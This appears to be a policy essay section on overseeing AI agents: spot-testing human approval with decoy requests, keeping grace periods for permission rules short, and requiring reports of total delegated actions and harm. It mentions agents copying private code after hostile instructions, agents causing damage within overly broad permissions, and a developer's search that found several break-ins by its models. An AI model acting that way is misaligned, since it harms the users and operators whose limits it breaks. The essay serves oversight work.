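Inspectors could test human approval by mixing harmless imitations of dangerous requests with real ones and counting how many of the imitations people refuse. If inspectors had checked only for an approval prompt, they would have passed the paid testers who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

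A supplier that knows these tests in advance can prepare for them. The tests also cost money, which is another reason to test shared platforms centrally and leave small firms to check only their own settings.

### Keeping grace periods short

A regulator who delays a rule on agents' permissions should expect that suppliers requesting too much access will wait to comply, as app developers did during Android's three-year transition. The EU's amendment postponed its high-risk duties by 16 months in most cases and by a year for regulated products. Anthropic planned to give enterprise administrators about a month to prepare for its new default. These periods aren't directly comparable, because a law requires far more preparation than a setting that an administrator can reverse.

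Small firms have a fair case for more time, especially while the technical standards are unfinished, but a regulator can give it to them without delaying the rule for everyone. It could apply the rule at once to new agents and new requests for access, much as GitHub made read-only access the default for new organisations first, and give small firms longer to change the agents they already run. It could also require any firm that uses the extra time to tell customers which limits are still missing, which would give the firm a reason not to delay.

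### Counting total delegation and total harm

A supplier could truthfully advertise that its agents had become safer per action even if total harm rose, as it did when the refund shop's risk fell from $9 to $6. To detect this, a regulator needs to know the number of actions, the amount of harm and some measure of how serious the harm was.

Existing reporting rules don't require these totals. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that large frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and, from January 2027, within 72 hours in New York. These rules are meant for single serious events, so thousands of wrong refunds would never appear in the reports.

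Definitions of an incident can also leave out a lot of harm. Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines an incident as a significant action that breaks the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. This definition would exclude an agent that copies private code because of a hostile instruction and, in most cases, an agent that does damage while staying within overly broad permissions.

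The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three break-ins. It then found a fourth, from January 2026, in records it had missed, and went on to search roughly 481 million records without finding any more of similar severity. Reports should therefore describe the search as well as the result, and regulators should avoid punishing a company merely for finding more incidents.

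Developers will object that usage figures are commercially sensitive, and the redactions in METR's November assessment suggest that they would defend such secrets firmly. A regulator could receive the exact numbers in confidence and publish ranges. In many cases small firms would not need to report, because the large developers whose models they use already count the actions. Harm is harder to measure, since the developer may never hear about a customer's wrong refund. Sending a short annual questionnaire to a random sample of small firms would probably be a cheaper way to estimate harm than requiring all of them to report it.
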